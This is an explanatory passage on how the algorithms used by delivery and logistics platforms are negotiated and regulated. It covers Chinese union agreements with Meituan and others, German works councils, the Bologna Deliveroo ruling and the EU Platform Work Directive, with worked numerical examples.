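California's quota law makes employers disclose their targets but mostly lets them choose the numbers. In China, the official trade union negotiates with delivery companies over the rules in their software, including how it assigns orders, estimates delivery times and calculates pay. The best-known companies are Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, which became Taobao Flash Sale in 2025. China has more than 10 million delivery riders, and platforms usually pay them per order.

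### How an estimate becomes a deadline

Before customers order a meal, Ele.me's app shows them when it should arrive. *Order Fulfillment Cycle Time Estimation for On-Demand Food Delivery* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that learns from past orders to predict the time between order and delivery. Customers take the prediction as a promise, so the dispatch software uses it as a deadline when assigning riders and planning routes.

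Meituan outlined its method in September 2021. Its system makes a similar prediction and calculates three minimum times: one from conditions in the city, one by adding up the stages of the delivery, and one from the distance. It uses the longest of these four times. Meituan said its dispatch program favours riders who have time to spare and are already heading the right way. The company has since made 11 rounds of disclosures about its algorithms, according to a Meituan researcher in *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

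Suppose that a much simpler dispatch program minimises

extra distance in kilometres + *a* × minutes late

An order is due in 30 minutes. Rider 1 would go 1 kilometre out of her way and arrive 4 minutes late. Rider 2 would go 3 kilometres out of his way and arrive on time. If the weight *a* is 0.4, rider 1 scores 2.6 and gets the order, because her shorter trip outweighs her lateness. If the platform then fines her for being late, it penalises her for a trade-off that the program made. If the limit were 35 minutes, neither rider would be late, and rider 1 would get the order whatever the value of *a*.

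Customers wanted fast delivery, so platforms fined riders for delays, even those the riders had not caused. In *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严*, a commentary in the newspaper National Business Daily, 王 (2026) mentions that slow restaurants and ten-minute waits for a lift could lead to a deduction.

The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* describes a 2020 investigation by the magazine Renwu, which found that Meituan and Ele.me had progressively cut delivery times and that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes. Critics objected that this made customers responsible for a problem the platform had created.

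A program that learns from past trips can tighten deadlines without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose a ride takes 12 minutes for riders who stop at red lights and 9 for those who don't. If half the riders stop, the average is 10.5 minutes. A program that uses this average as the deadline makes every law-abiding rider 1.5 minutes late. Some of them then start running the lights, and the average falls further. Minimum times like Meituan's can stop this process, but only if they are long enough for a rider who obeys the law.

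### Moderate limits instead of the strictest

In 2021 seven government departments told food delivery platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to loosen delivery time limits (北京商报, *平台企业完成劳动规则和算法协商重要调整*, 2026). The regulators' alternative is a principle called *suanfa quzhong*, roughly "the algorithm takes the middle".

Under this principle, a platform must still choose a time limit. Suppose that ten deliveries over the same route took 22, 24, 26, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 36 and 43 minutes. The strictest limit, 22 minutes, makes nine of the ten late. The median, 29 minutes, is literally the middle, but it makes five late. A limit of 36 minutes makes one late. A platform could call either 29 or 36 minutes moderate, so the effect on riders depends on which percentile it picks and on what happens to those who miss the limit.

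### From fines to points

Meituan has different rules for riders attached to a delivery station and for "crowdsourced" riders, who log in when they like. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, traces how, over several years, the company stopped fining riders for late deliveries. In 2022 it began replacing fines with service grades for station riders. In December 2024 it started a trial in Quanzhou for crowdsourced riders, who lost points for late deliveries and earned them for punctual ones. Under the version it adopted nationwide, riders who are late repeatedly and whose score falls too low must take training or stop receiving orders for a time.

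Taobao Flash Sale also uses points. *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (陆 and 陈, 2026) reports that its crowdsourced riders start with 70 points, gain points for smooth deliveries and lose at most 2 for each late one. Above 75 they get extra rewards. A rider with 76 points who is late once may drop to 74 and lose those rewards, so riders can still lose out by being late even though the platform no longer deducts money for it.

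A fine costs a rider the same amount for every late order, whereas a points system may cost nothing for the first few and a lot for the one that takes the rider below the threshold. Suppose the old fine was 3 yuan. A rider who earns 5,000 yuan in a month of 26 working days makes about 190 yuan a day, so a one-day suspension costs more than 60 fines would. Most riders may never get close to the threshold, and those riders are better off with points. Riders who do get close face pressure like that on Amazon's slowest pickers.

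### Stopping the clock at red lights

On 31 July 2026, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale began a trial in Suzhou that pauses the delivery countdown while riders wait at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that Meituan extended the trial to parts of Beijing on 13 August and to Wuxi four days later. The company expected to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year.

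The app combines live data from the traffic authorities with the rider's location, direction and route. When the rider stops at a red light, it shows the time remaining, records the wait and extends the delivery time limit by the same amount. Meituan says it previously estimated these waits from past data, which was less precise for electric bikes.

Take an order with a 30-minute limit and a route with four red lights of one minute each. A rider who runs them all needs 27 minutes, and one who stops needs 31:

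| | Limit without the pause | Result | Limit with the pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the lights (27 minutes) | 30 | 3 minutes early | 30 | 3 minutes early |
| Stops at the lights (31 minutes) | 30 | 1 minute late | 34 | 3 minutes early |

With the pause, running a red light no longer helps a rider meet the deadline, but it still saves time, which matters to riders paid by the order. The effect of the pause also depends on the basic time limit. Meituan's old estimate already allowed for red lights, so the company could subtract that allowance when it introduces the pause, and riders who stop would then gain little on average.

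Platforms also extend the time limit in bad weather, on difficult roads and when one rider hands an order to another. A slow restaurant no longer lowers the rider's service score. Customers' estimated arrival times assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour, which allows at least 12 minutes for a 3-kilometre ride. Xinhua also reports that platforms have begun showing customers a range of times instead of an exact minute, so a small delay no longer makes an order late.

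### The guidelines on negotiation

Ele.me signed China's first agreement on platform algorithms and labour rules in Shanghai in April 2025. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, reports that the city government brokered the agreement, which covered pay, dispatch, time estimates and route planning. The traffic police took part in the reform because they had found that the algorithm's effect on riders' delivery times and pay led to traffic offences. A nationwide agreement followed in September and put more emphasis on wages, labour protection and benefits. By the end of 2025, 15 platforms had signed agreements covering more than 20 million workers.

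In March 2026 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the labour ministry and two employers' bodies issued trial guidelines for such talks. 法治日报's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Legal Daily, sets out five core subjects:

- how the platform allocates orders
- workers' income and the platform's commission
- working hours and rest
- time estimates and route planning
- assessment, rewards and penalties

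The workers' side has at least five representatives. The platform company's union selects them, with guidance from the local or industry union. Workers can nominate themselves or be recommended by local unions, and the company union considers their "ideological and moral character", type of job, length of service, sex and region. It gives priority to people who have worked steadily on the platform for a long time. This makes the representatives more likely to know the work, but it gives occasional riders, whose needs may differ, less chance of a seat.

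The platform has to send the heads of departments such as algorithm development to the consultation, according to the People's Daily question-and-answer article *如何更好保障新就业形态劳动者权益* (2026). It must then turn the result into specific rules and build them into how the algorithm runs. This addresses a common weakness of consultation, which is that workers talk to managers who can't change the software.

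The process has three stages. The union first collects workers' views. In 2026 it held 68 meetings to do this, some of them at parcel depots and at rest stations it runs for riders. It then negotiates one agreement for the whole platform. Finally, local branches are supposed to hold a second round of talks, with the contractors that employ many of the riders, on how to apply the agreement.

In April, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the government issued wider guidelines on platform work. The Next Web reports that companies must negotiate over their algorithms if a union asks, and must supply the information needed for the talks. Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026) reports that companies must also submit algorithms for review, and that the government wants broadly standard labour practices by 2027.

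### What 18 platforms agreed to

On 26 November 2026 the federation announced that 18 platforms in food delivery, parcels, ride-hailing and road freight had signed agreements. These cover more than 25 million workers. 肖 (2026), in *协商成果“含金量”体现在哪？*, reports the main terms from the federation's press conference:

| Subject | Platform | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the rules | SF (parcels) | 30 days' public notice of major changes to dispatch, pay rates or assessment |
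| Lateness | Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale | No deductions for late deliveries |
| Commission | Lalamove (freight) | Overall rate cut to about 9 per cent |
| Minimum pay | Didi, T3 (ride-hailing) | "Local hourly minimum wage standard" written into the agreement |
| Complaints | ZTO (parcels) | Review and appeal procedure for malicious complaints by customers |
| Appeals | T3 | Result within 72 hours |

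The platforms had already made some of these promises. Meituan had announced in August 2025 that it would end lateness fines by the end of that year, so its 2026 agreement only commits it to keep that policy. The agreement still has some value, because a company can reverse its own policy more easily than a term it has signed with a union.

华尔街见闻's *美团：将提高超重、体积大、步行上下楼等较难配送订单计费权重*, an item on a financial news site, reports that under its agreement Meituan will also give more weight in its pay formula to heavy orders, bulky orders and those that involve climbing stairs. The company will also pay more in special weather, improve its estimates of how long restaurants take, and extend the red-light pause. The item gives no figures for these changes. If an order pays 5 yuan and carrying it upstairs adds 0.50, Meituan could keep its promise by raising the supplement to 0.55 or by doubling it.

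Drivers' minimum pay also depends on how working time is defined, as it did for Uber drivers in Britain. Suppose the minimum is 24 yuan an hour and a driver is logged in for ten hours, six of them on trips. The driver is owed 240 yuan if all the hours count and 144 if only the trips do. The labour ministry's guidelines on rest and pay, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, define working time as the time spent on orders plus an allowance for necessary waiting, preparation and physical needs. The company negotiates the size of the allowance with the union or workers' representatives. With an allowance of two hours, the driver would be owed at least 192 yuan.

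Under the same guidelines, the two sides agree on a maximum working day, after which the system must stop sending orders for a while. This is a hard constraint in a dispatch program. Meituan already logs riders off after 12 hours of deliveries. 姜 and 甘 (2026), in *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？*, interviewed a rider whom the system had logged off more than 200 times in a little over a year. He said he had worked such long hours because of financial pressure and was now less tired. A limit on hours reduces fatigue, but it also reduces income unless pay per order rises. Riders who use several platforms can also log in to another one, so a limit that each company applies separately may not cap their total hours.

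### Who speaks for the riders

Chinese law permits only one trade union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. Riders who think it has negotiated a bad deal can't form or join a rival union. The platform's union also chooses the negotiators, whereas German employees elect their works councils. The federation's officials are the main source for what the talks achieved, and they have an interest in presenting the talks as a success.

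Yan Tian, a legal scholar at Peking University, defends the system in the article by 陆 and 陈. Platform workers are numerous, scattered and often on the move, so they are hard to organise company by company. Industry-wide unions can represent them more strongly. Yan also praises the informal meetings, which ordinary workers and academics can attend, and argues that talks about the algorithm prevent disputes that would otherwise reach the courts.

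Another advantage of bargaining across an industry is that a platform might accept a rule for everyone that it would refuse to adopt alone. 赵 reports that individual platforms had hesitated to relax their rules because whoever moved first lost out. If two platforms both promise delivery in 30 minutes and one changes to 35, impatient customers move to the other. If both change, neither loses customers to the other, although some people may order less.

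Riders' leverage in these talks comes largely from the state. In February 2026 seven government departments called in 16 companies, including Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and Didi, for official guidance on how they treat workers. State pressure can produce results faster than a strike by scattered riders, but it lasts only as long as the government wants, and officials can decide which demands go too far.

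Customers and restaurants do not take part in the negotiations, although slower delivery or higher pay for riders may leave them worse off. The platform will probably represent customers' interest in fast delivery, since it loses orders when they are dissatisfied.

### Evidence on accidents, pay and waiting

The accident figures that The Next Web cites predate the reforms. In Shanghai, accidents injured or killed one rider every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, riders committed about 10,000 traffic violations in the first seven months of 2018, and there were 155 injuries or deaths. Li reports that violations and accidents involving riders have fallen since Ele.me changed its algorithm, but gives no numbers. Smart helmets, which let riders use the app by voice, arrived in the same period and may explain part of any fall.

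Evidence on pay is similarly limited. In a 2023 survey, about half of food delivery riders earned between 4,000 and 5,999 yuan a month ($563 to $845), and only 7 per cent earned more than 8,000. No comparable survey covers the period since the agreements. One Ele.me rider, a team leader, told Li that newcomers now earn more and pay fewer fines, but his opinion cannot replace pay records.

The closest thing to a measurement of the effect on customers comes from China's market regulator. In 2022, when Meituan began replacing fines for station riders, the share of riders' orders that led to a fine fell by 52 per cent. Per order, customers chased late deliveries 43 per cent less often and left 67 per cent fewer bad reviews. These figures don't show how long customers waited, however, and a customer told to expect food in 40 minutes will complain less after 38 minutes than one promised it in 30.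 Meituan says that customers' experience also remained stable during its later trials with points, but it has not published the waiting times needed to check this.

Ele.me told Li that its new algorithm combines 90 per cent of orders, pairing a long trip with a short one nearby. This can raise a rider's hourly income and reduce the distance travelled, but it can also mean that the rider has two deadlines to meet and takes one customer's food to another address first.

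### Riders beyond the agreements

The federation counts more than 84 million platform workers in China, so the 18 agreements cover about 30 per cent of them at most. 王 points out that small platforms, franchises and chains of subcontractors remain outside the agreements, and that signing one does not guarantee that riders will see its terms in their pay or their appeals. The Next Web reports that companies only narrowly implemented earlier government guidelines from 2021, and that delivery times continued to shrink.

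The central algorithm controls only part of how riders work, even at Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. 束 (2024) found in *算法协作* that local managers at food delivery stations balance automatic dispatch with their own interventions, while riders develop their own understanding of how the system works. As at Gap, managers can use this discretion for or against the people they manage. The federation's plans for 2027 therefore matter to riders as much as the agreements do. They include local talks in cities with many orders, an expert committee on algorithms, and prompt publication of what each platform has agreed to (Yicai Global, *China’s National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers*, 2026).

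Binding rules may cover more workers than bargaining does. The labour ministry published draft rules on 8 October 2026 and took comments for a month. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) reports that platforms would have to build reasonable targets into their algorithms, avoid incentives that encourage overwork, and explain the relevant rules to workers and the authorities. They would have 48 hours to investigate and answer a worker's challenge over pay, hours, assessment or a blocked account. A person would have to review any decision to suspend a worker's orders, including those of riders who run out of points. Platforms would also be mainly responsible for overseeing how their contractors treat riders.

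## German firms: works councils and the design of the system

In Germany, elected works councils do the negotiating that platform unions do in China. A council represents everyone at a site, whether or not they belong to a union. Employees can elect one wherever at least five people work permanently, but many larger firms have no council because the law doesn't require anyone to hold an election.

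### Information, consultation and consent

The Works Constitution Act gives councils a mere hearing on some matters and a right to withhold consent on others. In the English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, these rights matter most for software that manages work:

| Matter | Council's right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for new working procedures, including the use of AI | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
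| Technology for monitoring behaviour or performance | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |
| Start and end of working hours, breaks, spread of hours over the week | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |
| Bonus rates and methods of pay | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |
| Staff questionnaires and general criteria for assessing people | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |

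Consultation has to start early enough for the council's objections to affect the plans. The council can ask at any time for documents it needs. Its members must keep trade secrets confidential, which weakens the argument that a program's formula is too secret to show them.

The Act's rule on monitoring refers to devices "designed to monitor" staff, but according to *Can the works council act as an employer?*, an article by the law firm Noerr, the Federal Labour Court applies it to any device suitable for monitoring. A rota program that logs who swapped which shift could therefore qualify even if no manager ever opens the log. *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, tells employers to consider the council's rights to information and consent in every AI project, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to inform the council only about high-risk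 systems.

The Act does not mention objective functions or weights, so a council can influence them only through the matters in the table. For example, the Munich scheduling tool assigns people to shifts, so a council could withhold its consent until the firm limited how many badly matched jobs any one worker gets. The council would probably also have a say over the tool's questionnaire. But if a program changed only the order of tasks and recorded nothing about individuals, the council might be entitled only to consultation.

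Where the Act requires the council's consent, the employer can't act without it, as Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains. If talks fail, either side can call in the conciliation committee. Employer and council send equal numbers of members, and a neutral chair votes only to break a tie. The committee must consider the interests of both the firm and its employees, and its ruling takes the place of an agreement. The employer pays for the proceedings. A council can therefore delay a system and improve its terms, but can't be sure of stopping it.

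The resulting works agreement binds the employer directly. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice. On matters that require consent, though, its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them, so an employer can't remove a limit on monitoring by letting the agreement expire.

In 2021 the Works Council Modernisation Act made it easier for councils to get technical help. A council could already consult an expert, but only if its work required one. Since the reform, the law treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details, so they can still disagree about who the expert is and what the advice costs. CEPS, which wants workers' representatives to help weigh workers' criteria against cost, cites the reform as a good example.

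The right depends on the term "artificial intelligence", which the Act does not define. *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that people negotiate over many different technologies under the label of AI. An employer could argue that a rota program with fixed rules is not AI.

### What a right to block is worth

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for where two sides will settle if neither can act without the other. Each possible agreement brings each side some benefit, and failing to agree leaves each with some fallback. Nash's rule picks the option with the largest value of

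(owner's benefit − owner's fallback) × (workers' benefit − workers' fallback)

and excludes any option that leaves either side worse off than its fallback.

Suppose that a warehouse is choosing between three designs for its software, and that the old system counts as 0 for both sides:

| Design | Owner | Workers | Product if no agreement means 0 for both | Product if no agreement means 0 for the owner and −3 for workers |
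|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Times each worker | 10 | −4 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2. Records team totals only | 8 | 2 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 × 5 = **40** |
| 3. Records team totals and caps the pace | 5 | 4 | 5 × 4 = **20** | 5 × 7 = 35 |

An owner who may decide alone picks design 1, which leaves the workers worse off than before. If the workers can block a change and the old system stays in place without an agreement, they would reject design 1, and design 3 has the largest product of the owner's and workers' gains. Moving from design 2 to design 3 doubles the workers' gain and cuts the owner's by less than half.

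Adding the two sides' benefits requires a common scale. With the scores as given, design 2 has the higher total, 10 against 9 for design 3. If the workers had used numbers ten times as large, the totals would be 28 and 45, and design 3 would win. The products would be 160 and 200, in the same order as before. Like voting by rank, Nash's rule avoids comparing one side's points with the other's.

The last column shows that the outcome depends heavily on the fallback. If the owner can credibly threaten to move the work elsewhere, leaving the workers 3 worse off, the workers have more to lose if the talks fail, and the outcome is design 2. The conciliation committee also changes the fallback. If both sides expect it to order design 2, the owner has no reason to accept design 3, and they will probably settle on design 2 without going to the committee. The council's main advantage is then that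 the owner has to wait for a ruling, which the council is in no hurry to get.

If the points were euros, both sides could do better than design 3. The owner could adopt design 2 and pay the workers 2.5, which would leave the owner with 5.5 and the workers with 4.5. A German works council often can't make this trade, because works agreements are not allowed to cover pay that collective agreements normally set. It may be able to bargain for something else, such as better equipment.

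This calculation leaves out customers, even if a cap on the pace delays their parcels. It treats the workers as one person with one score, although a cap may suit a picker with a bad back and annoy a colleague who wants a bonus. Nash's rule also takes the list of designs as given and assumes that both sides know how each design would affect them, which they often have to find out first when the software is new.

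### Testing a simulation in three factories

People can try a system before they negotiate over it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, OECD, July 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which workers at three German manufacturing firms used a simulation of an algorithmic management system. The experiment varied the simulation in ways that affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed how such a system should work.

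They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs. This would resemble the shop's move away from rota D, which could be changed to help the staff without making the owner worse off.

However, the claim that productivity was preserved rests on participants' opinions, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. A simulation also puts no one's bonus or job at risk, so it may be easier to agree on than a system that the firm will run for years. Milanez calls for further studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The experiment makes it plausible that consultation can uncover designs that both sides prefer, but a study of three firms can't show how often such designs exist.

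### Sensors in a logistics company

A works council can negotiate good terms and still leave workers with little say over what the software is for. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) is a study of a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees in Europe, referred to as LogisticsCorp. The company's central production managers wanted to know why some sites worked faster than others, so they hired a software firm that attaches sensors to workers and to fixed points in the building. Each sensor produces 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second, and a program uses these to recognise movements such as walking, bending and lifting.

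Such a system could monitor each worker in real time, so the company needed the works councils' consent. The central council's IT committee examined the software, and the software firm commissioned a report from an independent data protection officer. Four sites then tested the system, each with the approval of its own council. The agreement that followed contained these terms:

- workers may refuse to take part
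- the company uses the data only anonymously, and never to assess individuals
- the sensors record nothing during breaks
- the purpose is to improve work processes

These terms work as hard constraints on how the company uses the data. Managers also promised not to cut jobs. The analysis led to shorter walking routes, new packaging machines at bottlenecks, and new racking where people had to bend or reach too much. Some of these changes help both the owner and the workers. Among other things, the program calculated the share of unergonomic movements.

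Engineers asked workers about awkward workstations, faulty machines and waiting times before and during the measurements. Workers also had some power to spoil the results. The engineers reported that people who distrusted the measurements left their sensors off or deliberately worked more slowly. Some workers at LogisticsCorp called themselves "lab rats". The explanations workers received were too technical, so those who cooperated mostly did so because they trusted their works council and shift leaders.

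Once the company had the data, it no longer needed the workers' help. Engineers at headquarters went through as many as 500 charts per project and worked out improvements with local managers. The company held no workshops in which workers could help interpret the charts or suggest solutions. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system concentrated knowledge at headquarters and disempowered workers, although the managers had not set out to create a surveillance regime. They also talked to the software firm and interviewed managers at other customers of the firm, but could not identify any company that used the technology to empower workers.

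Anonymous data can also increase the pressure on workers. The company intended to use the best sites' figures to set targets for the others. If the fastest site packs a parcel in 50 seconds and the rest take 60, a target of 50 seconds puts pressure on everyone at the slower sites, even though nobody knows who packed which parcel. An agreement that protects individuals' data does not prevent this. To prevent it, a works council would have to bargain over how the company sets the targets.

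The study can't show how much difference the council made. The production managers had no particular savings target at the start, so they might have avoided individual monitoring anyway. The study also doesn't describe any earlier workshops that the sensors replaced, so the workers' loss of influence is partly a loss of opportunities they could have had. The researchers conducted 16 formal interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists, but spoke to workers only informally during a two-day visit. They advise employee representatives to push for a role in using the system, as well as for data protection.

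### A council that cannot see the parameters

At LogisticsCorp, managers needed the council's help to win over the staff. *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector* (Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo, 2024) describes a company where relations were hostile. The company employs about 10,000 couriers in Germany, around a fifth of them full time (Wotschack, Butollo and colleagues, 2023, *Co-determining Algorithmic Management and Artificial intelligence at work?*). An app assigns their orders, plans their routes and tracks their location and speed. The company profits mainly from platform fees and treats delivery as a cost, so it wants the app to keep routes short and couriers busy.

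The researchers found no evidence that the app automatically punishes slow couriers. The app shows late arrivals in red but imposes no penalty, and couriers do not have to complete more than two deliveries an hour. The works council suspects that managers use the data informally in appraisals. The researchers could not rule this out, and couriers who fear it may behave as if it were true. One courier worried that the app would send unattractive orders to anyone who complained.

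The council has the right to negotiate over the app but struggles to work out what to ask for. It considered demanding that the app record couriers' locations less often. This would protect their privacy, but the council didn't know whether the app would then assign couriers worse orders, and the company did not tell it. One member described the search for the right issues as "poking around in the dark". The council has used the 2021 reform to bring in an outside expert, and some members and couriers have used their own programming skills to reconstruct how the app works.

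In terms of the Nash example, this council can block a design without knowing how the design scores for workers. The company depends on frequent software updates, and the council can delay them by withholding consent. It uses this leverage to win concessions on matters unrelated to the software. These concessions partly make up for what the council doesn't know about the app, but the company may have to wait for an update that would also have helped couriers or customers.

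Most of the council's priorities are older subjects of labour disputes, such as pay, bikes, work phones and the fair distribution of shifts, but some are choices about what the app optimises. The company wants the delivery area to be as large as possible, while couriers want their last delivery of the day to end near home. The dispatch program could include either wish as a constraint or a weighted term. Couriers also have to compete for shifts every week in their own time, and some apply while out delivering.

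Wotschack and colleagues suggest that councils in this position could regulate the software's effects, such as workload, hours and safety, instead of its inner workings. The company already limits the distance of an order. A council can check such a limit against couriers' records without seeing the formula, and the limit still applies after a software update. But the council has to anticipate each harm it wants to prevent.

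The trade union wants a collective agreement under which the company would hand over its data without being asked, end live tracking and compensate couriers for losses caused by faults in the app. The company refuses to negotiate one. The council is divided, since most of its members come from a grassroots movement and would rather have new laws, or better enforcement of existing ones. The study is based on interviews with only 11 people. Those who spoke for the company were communications and public affairs managers and a recruiter, so the study gives a fuller account of the council's difficulties than of the company's reasons.

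### The dispute over the law

Employers want to restrict and speed up councils' participation in certain cases so that they can act more freely in crises and when restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). Delay is expensive for a firm that needs a new system quickly, but it also gives a council much of its bargaining power, so a faster procedure could weaken councils even if their formal rights stayed the same. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, rejected the proposals a day later (dpa-AFX's *IG Metall*, 2026). In December 2026, the national federations of unions and employers agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI, but not on the role of co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

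Some supporters of works councils also doubt that councils can deal with AI alone. AI projects are often global, and HIIG points out that a council may have to negotiate with managers abroad who do not know German law. Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the unions' research foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI for staff, but that rules that apply beyond individual companies will be essential in the medium term.

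## European Union law: rights to know and contest what the system weighs

The rules Klengel wants, which would apply beyond individual companies, can come from general law as well as from laws about software. In Italy, three trade unions used anti-discrimination law to challenge the formula that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. The labour court in Bologna ruled for the unions on 31 December 2020. Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, Deliveroo's conscious algorithm*, calls this the first time a court in Europe had questioned how an algorithmic management system treats workers.

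### A ranking that ignored reasons

Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021) describes how Deliveroo's riders could book work sessions every Monday for the following week. The 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics could open the calendar at 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent at 3 p.m. and everyone else at 5 p.m. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours when he was in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

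The statistics were two indices, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker who wanted to protect their score had to turn up for work. Cancelling more than 24 hours ahead did not lower the score, but it gave Deliveroo time to find a replacement, which would have defeated the strike.

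Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated the indices. A simple version of the first would be

reliability = sessions attended / sessions booked

Suppose 100 riders each book 20 sessions. Ninety attend all of them and score 100 per cent. Ten go on strike for two sessions and score 90 per cent. The first two groups have room for 40 riders, and 90 riders rank above the strikers, so every striker has to wait until 5 p.m. A rider who skipped two sessions to watch football would get the same score as a striker.

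The court held that this equal treatment was indirect discrimination: a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. The judge counted union activity among the "personal beliefs" that Italian law protects, and applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill, had a disability or were looking after a sick child. The system used missed sessions as a proxy for unreliability, which was inaccurate for these riders.

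An employer can justify indirect discrimination by proving that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Deliveroo replied mainly that riders were self-employed, that booking was optional and that the system freed unused sessions for others. The judge found these arguments too abstract. She objected only to the lack of any exception for legally protected reasons, not to rewarding early cancellation. Deliveroo's own witness had said that staff corrected a rider's statistics after certain accidents and after a system crash. The company could therefore take reasons into account, but had chosen not to for strikes and illness.

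The company could easily repair the formula by leaving excused sessions out of both the numerator and the denominator, so that a striker scores 18 out of 18. But it would then have to learn why people were absent, which may mean collecting data about illness or union activity. It could let riders tick a single box for any protected reason, although false claims would then be harder to detect.

According to *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*, a summary by the International Organisation of Employers, the court awarded €50,000 in damages and ordered Deliveroo to publicise the decision. The company had stopped using the statistics for bookings eight weeks earlier. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used ‘Discriminatory’ Algorithm* called the system "historic" and said that riders overwhelmingly value flexibility. Deliveroo told the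 court that "Frank", the name many accounts give to the ranking, was a separate program for assigning orders.

*Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) suggests that anti-discrimination law may be more effective than other routes at protecting people whose employment status is disputed. But this law helps only where a formula harms a protected group more than others, so it does not help against a dispatch program that sets impossible deadlines for every rider.

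### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with the software itself. Each EU member state has to turn the directive into national law. It covers companies that organise paid work at customers' request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It does not cover shops and hospitals that schedule their own staff.

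Its main duties differ in how far they reach into a program's goal:

| Article | Duty of the platform | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not to process data on emotions or private conversations, or use data to predict strikes or infer health or union membership | The formula's inputs |
| 9 | To disclose the main parameters and their relative importance | The formula, in outline |
| 10 | To evaluate the effects of decisions at least every two years | The formula, if the evaluation finds discrimination or infringed rights |
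| 10(5) | To have a person take any decision to suspend or dismiss | Single decisions |
| 11 | To explain decisions and review them on request | Mainly single decisions |
| 12 | Not to put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health | The formula, as a hard constraint |
| 13 | To consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system | The formula, without a veto |

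The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the disclosure rules as the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties. Platforms must give workers a concise version of the disclosure by their first working day, and a detailed one on request. They must give workers' representatives the detailed version before using the system, and again before any change that affects working conditions.

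The text does not clearly require the platform to disclose its objective function. Article 9 requires the platform to disclose the aim of monitoring systems. For decision-making systems, it requires disclosure of the categories of data, the main parameters and their relative importance, but does not mention what the program is designed to maximise. A rider might learn that the distance to the restaurant counts for more than past ratings without learning that the program is minimising the platform's cost per order.

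Relative importance is also harder to state than it sounds. Take the dispatch formula from the Chinese delivery example, with a weight of 0.4 on lateness:

extra distance in kilometres + 0.4 × minutes late

Distance has the larger weight, at 1 per kilometre against 0.4 per minute of lateness. But if the available riders differ by up to 2 kilometres in distance and up to 10 minutes in lateness, distance can change the score by 2 points and lateness by 4, so lateness usually matters more. Measuring distance in metres would reduce its weight to 0.001 without changing any rider's score. The Directive doesn't say how to measure importance, so a platform could formally comply by ranking its factors by weight and still mislead people about which ones matter most.

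Representatives can check part of the result without seeing the formula. Under Article 17, they can ask for regular workers' average weekly hours and average income. These averages would show a general fall in hourly pay, but not whether some riders get 40 hours a week and others two.

### From one decision to the whole system

A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. For serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, compared with 48 hours in China's draft rules. The platform must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot.

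These rights apply to single decisions, but Article 11 also requires the platform to prevent similar decisions in future, if appropriate by modifying the system or ceasing to use it. A Deliveroo rider who lost priority because of a strike could have used this requirement to force a change in the formula for everyone, but a rider who lost it by oversleeping could only have obtained an explanation.

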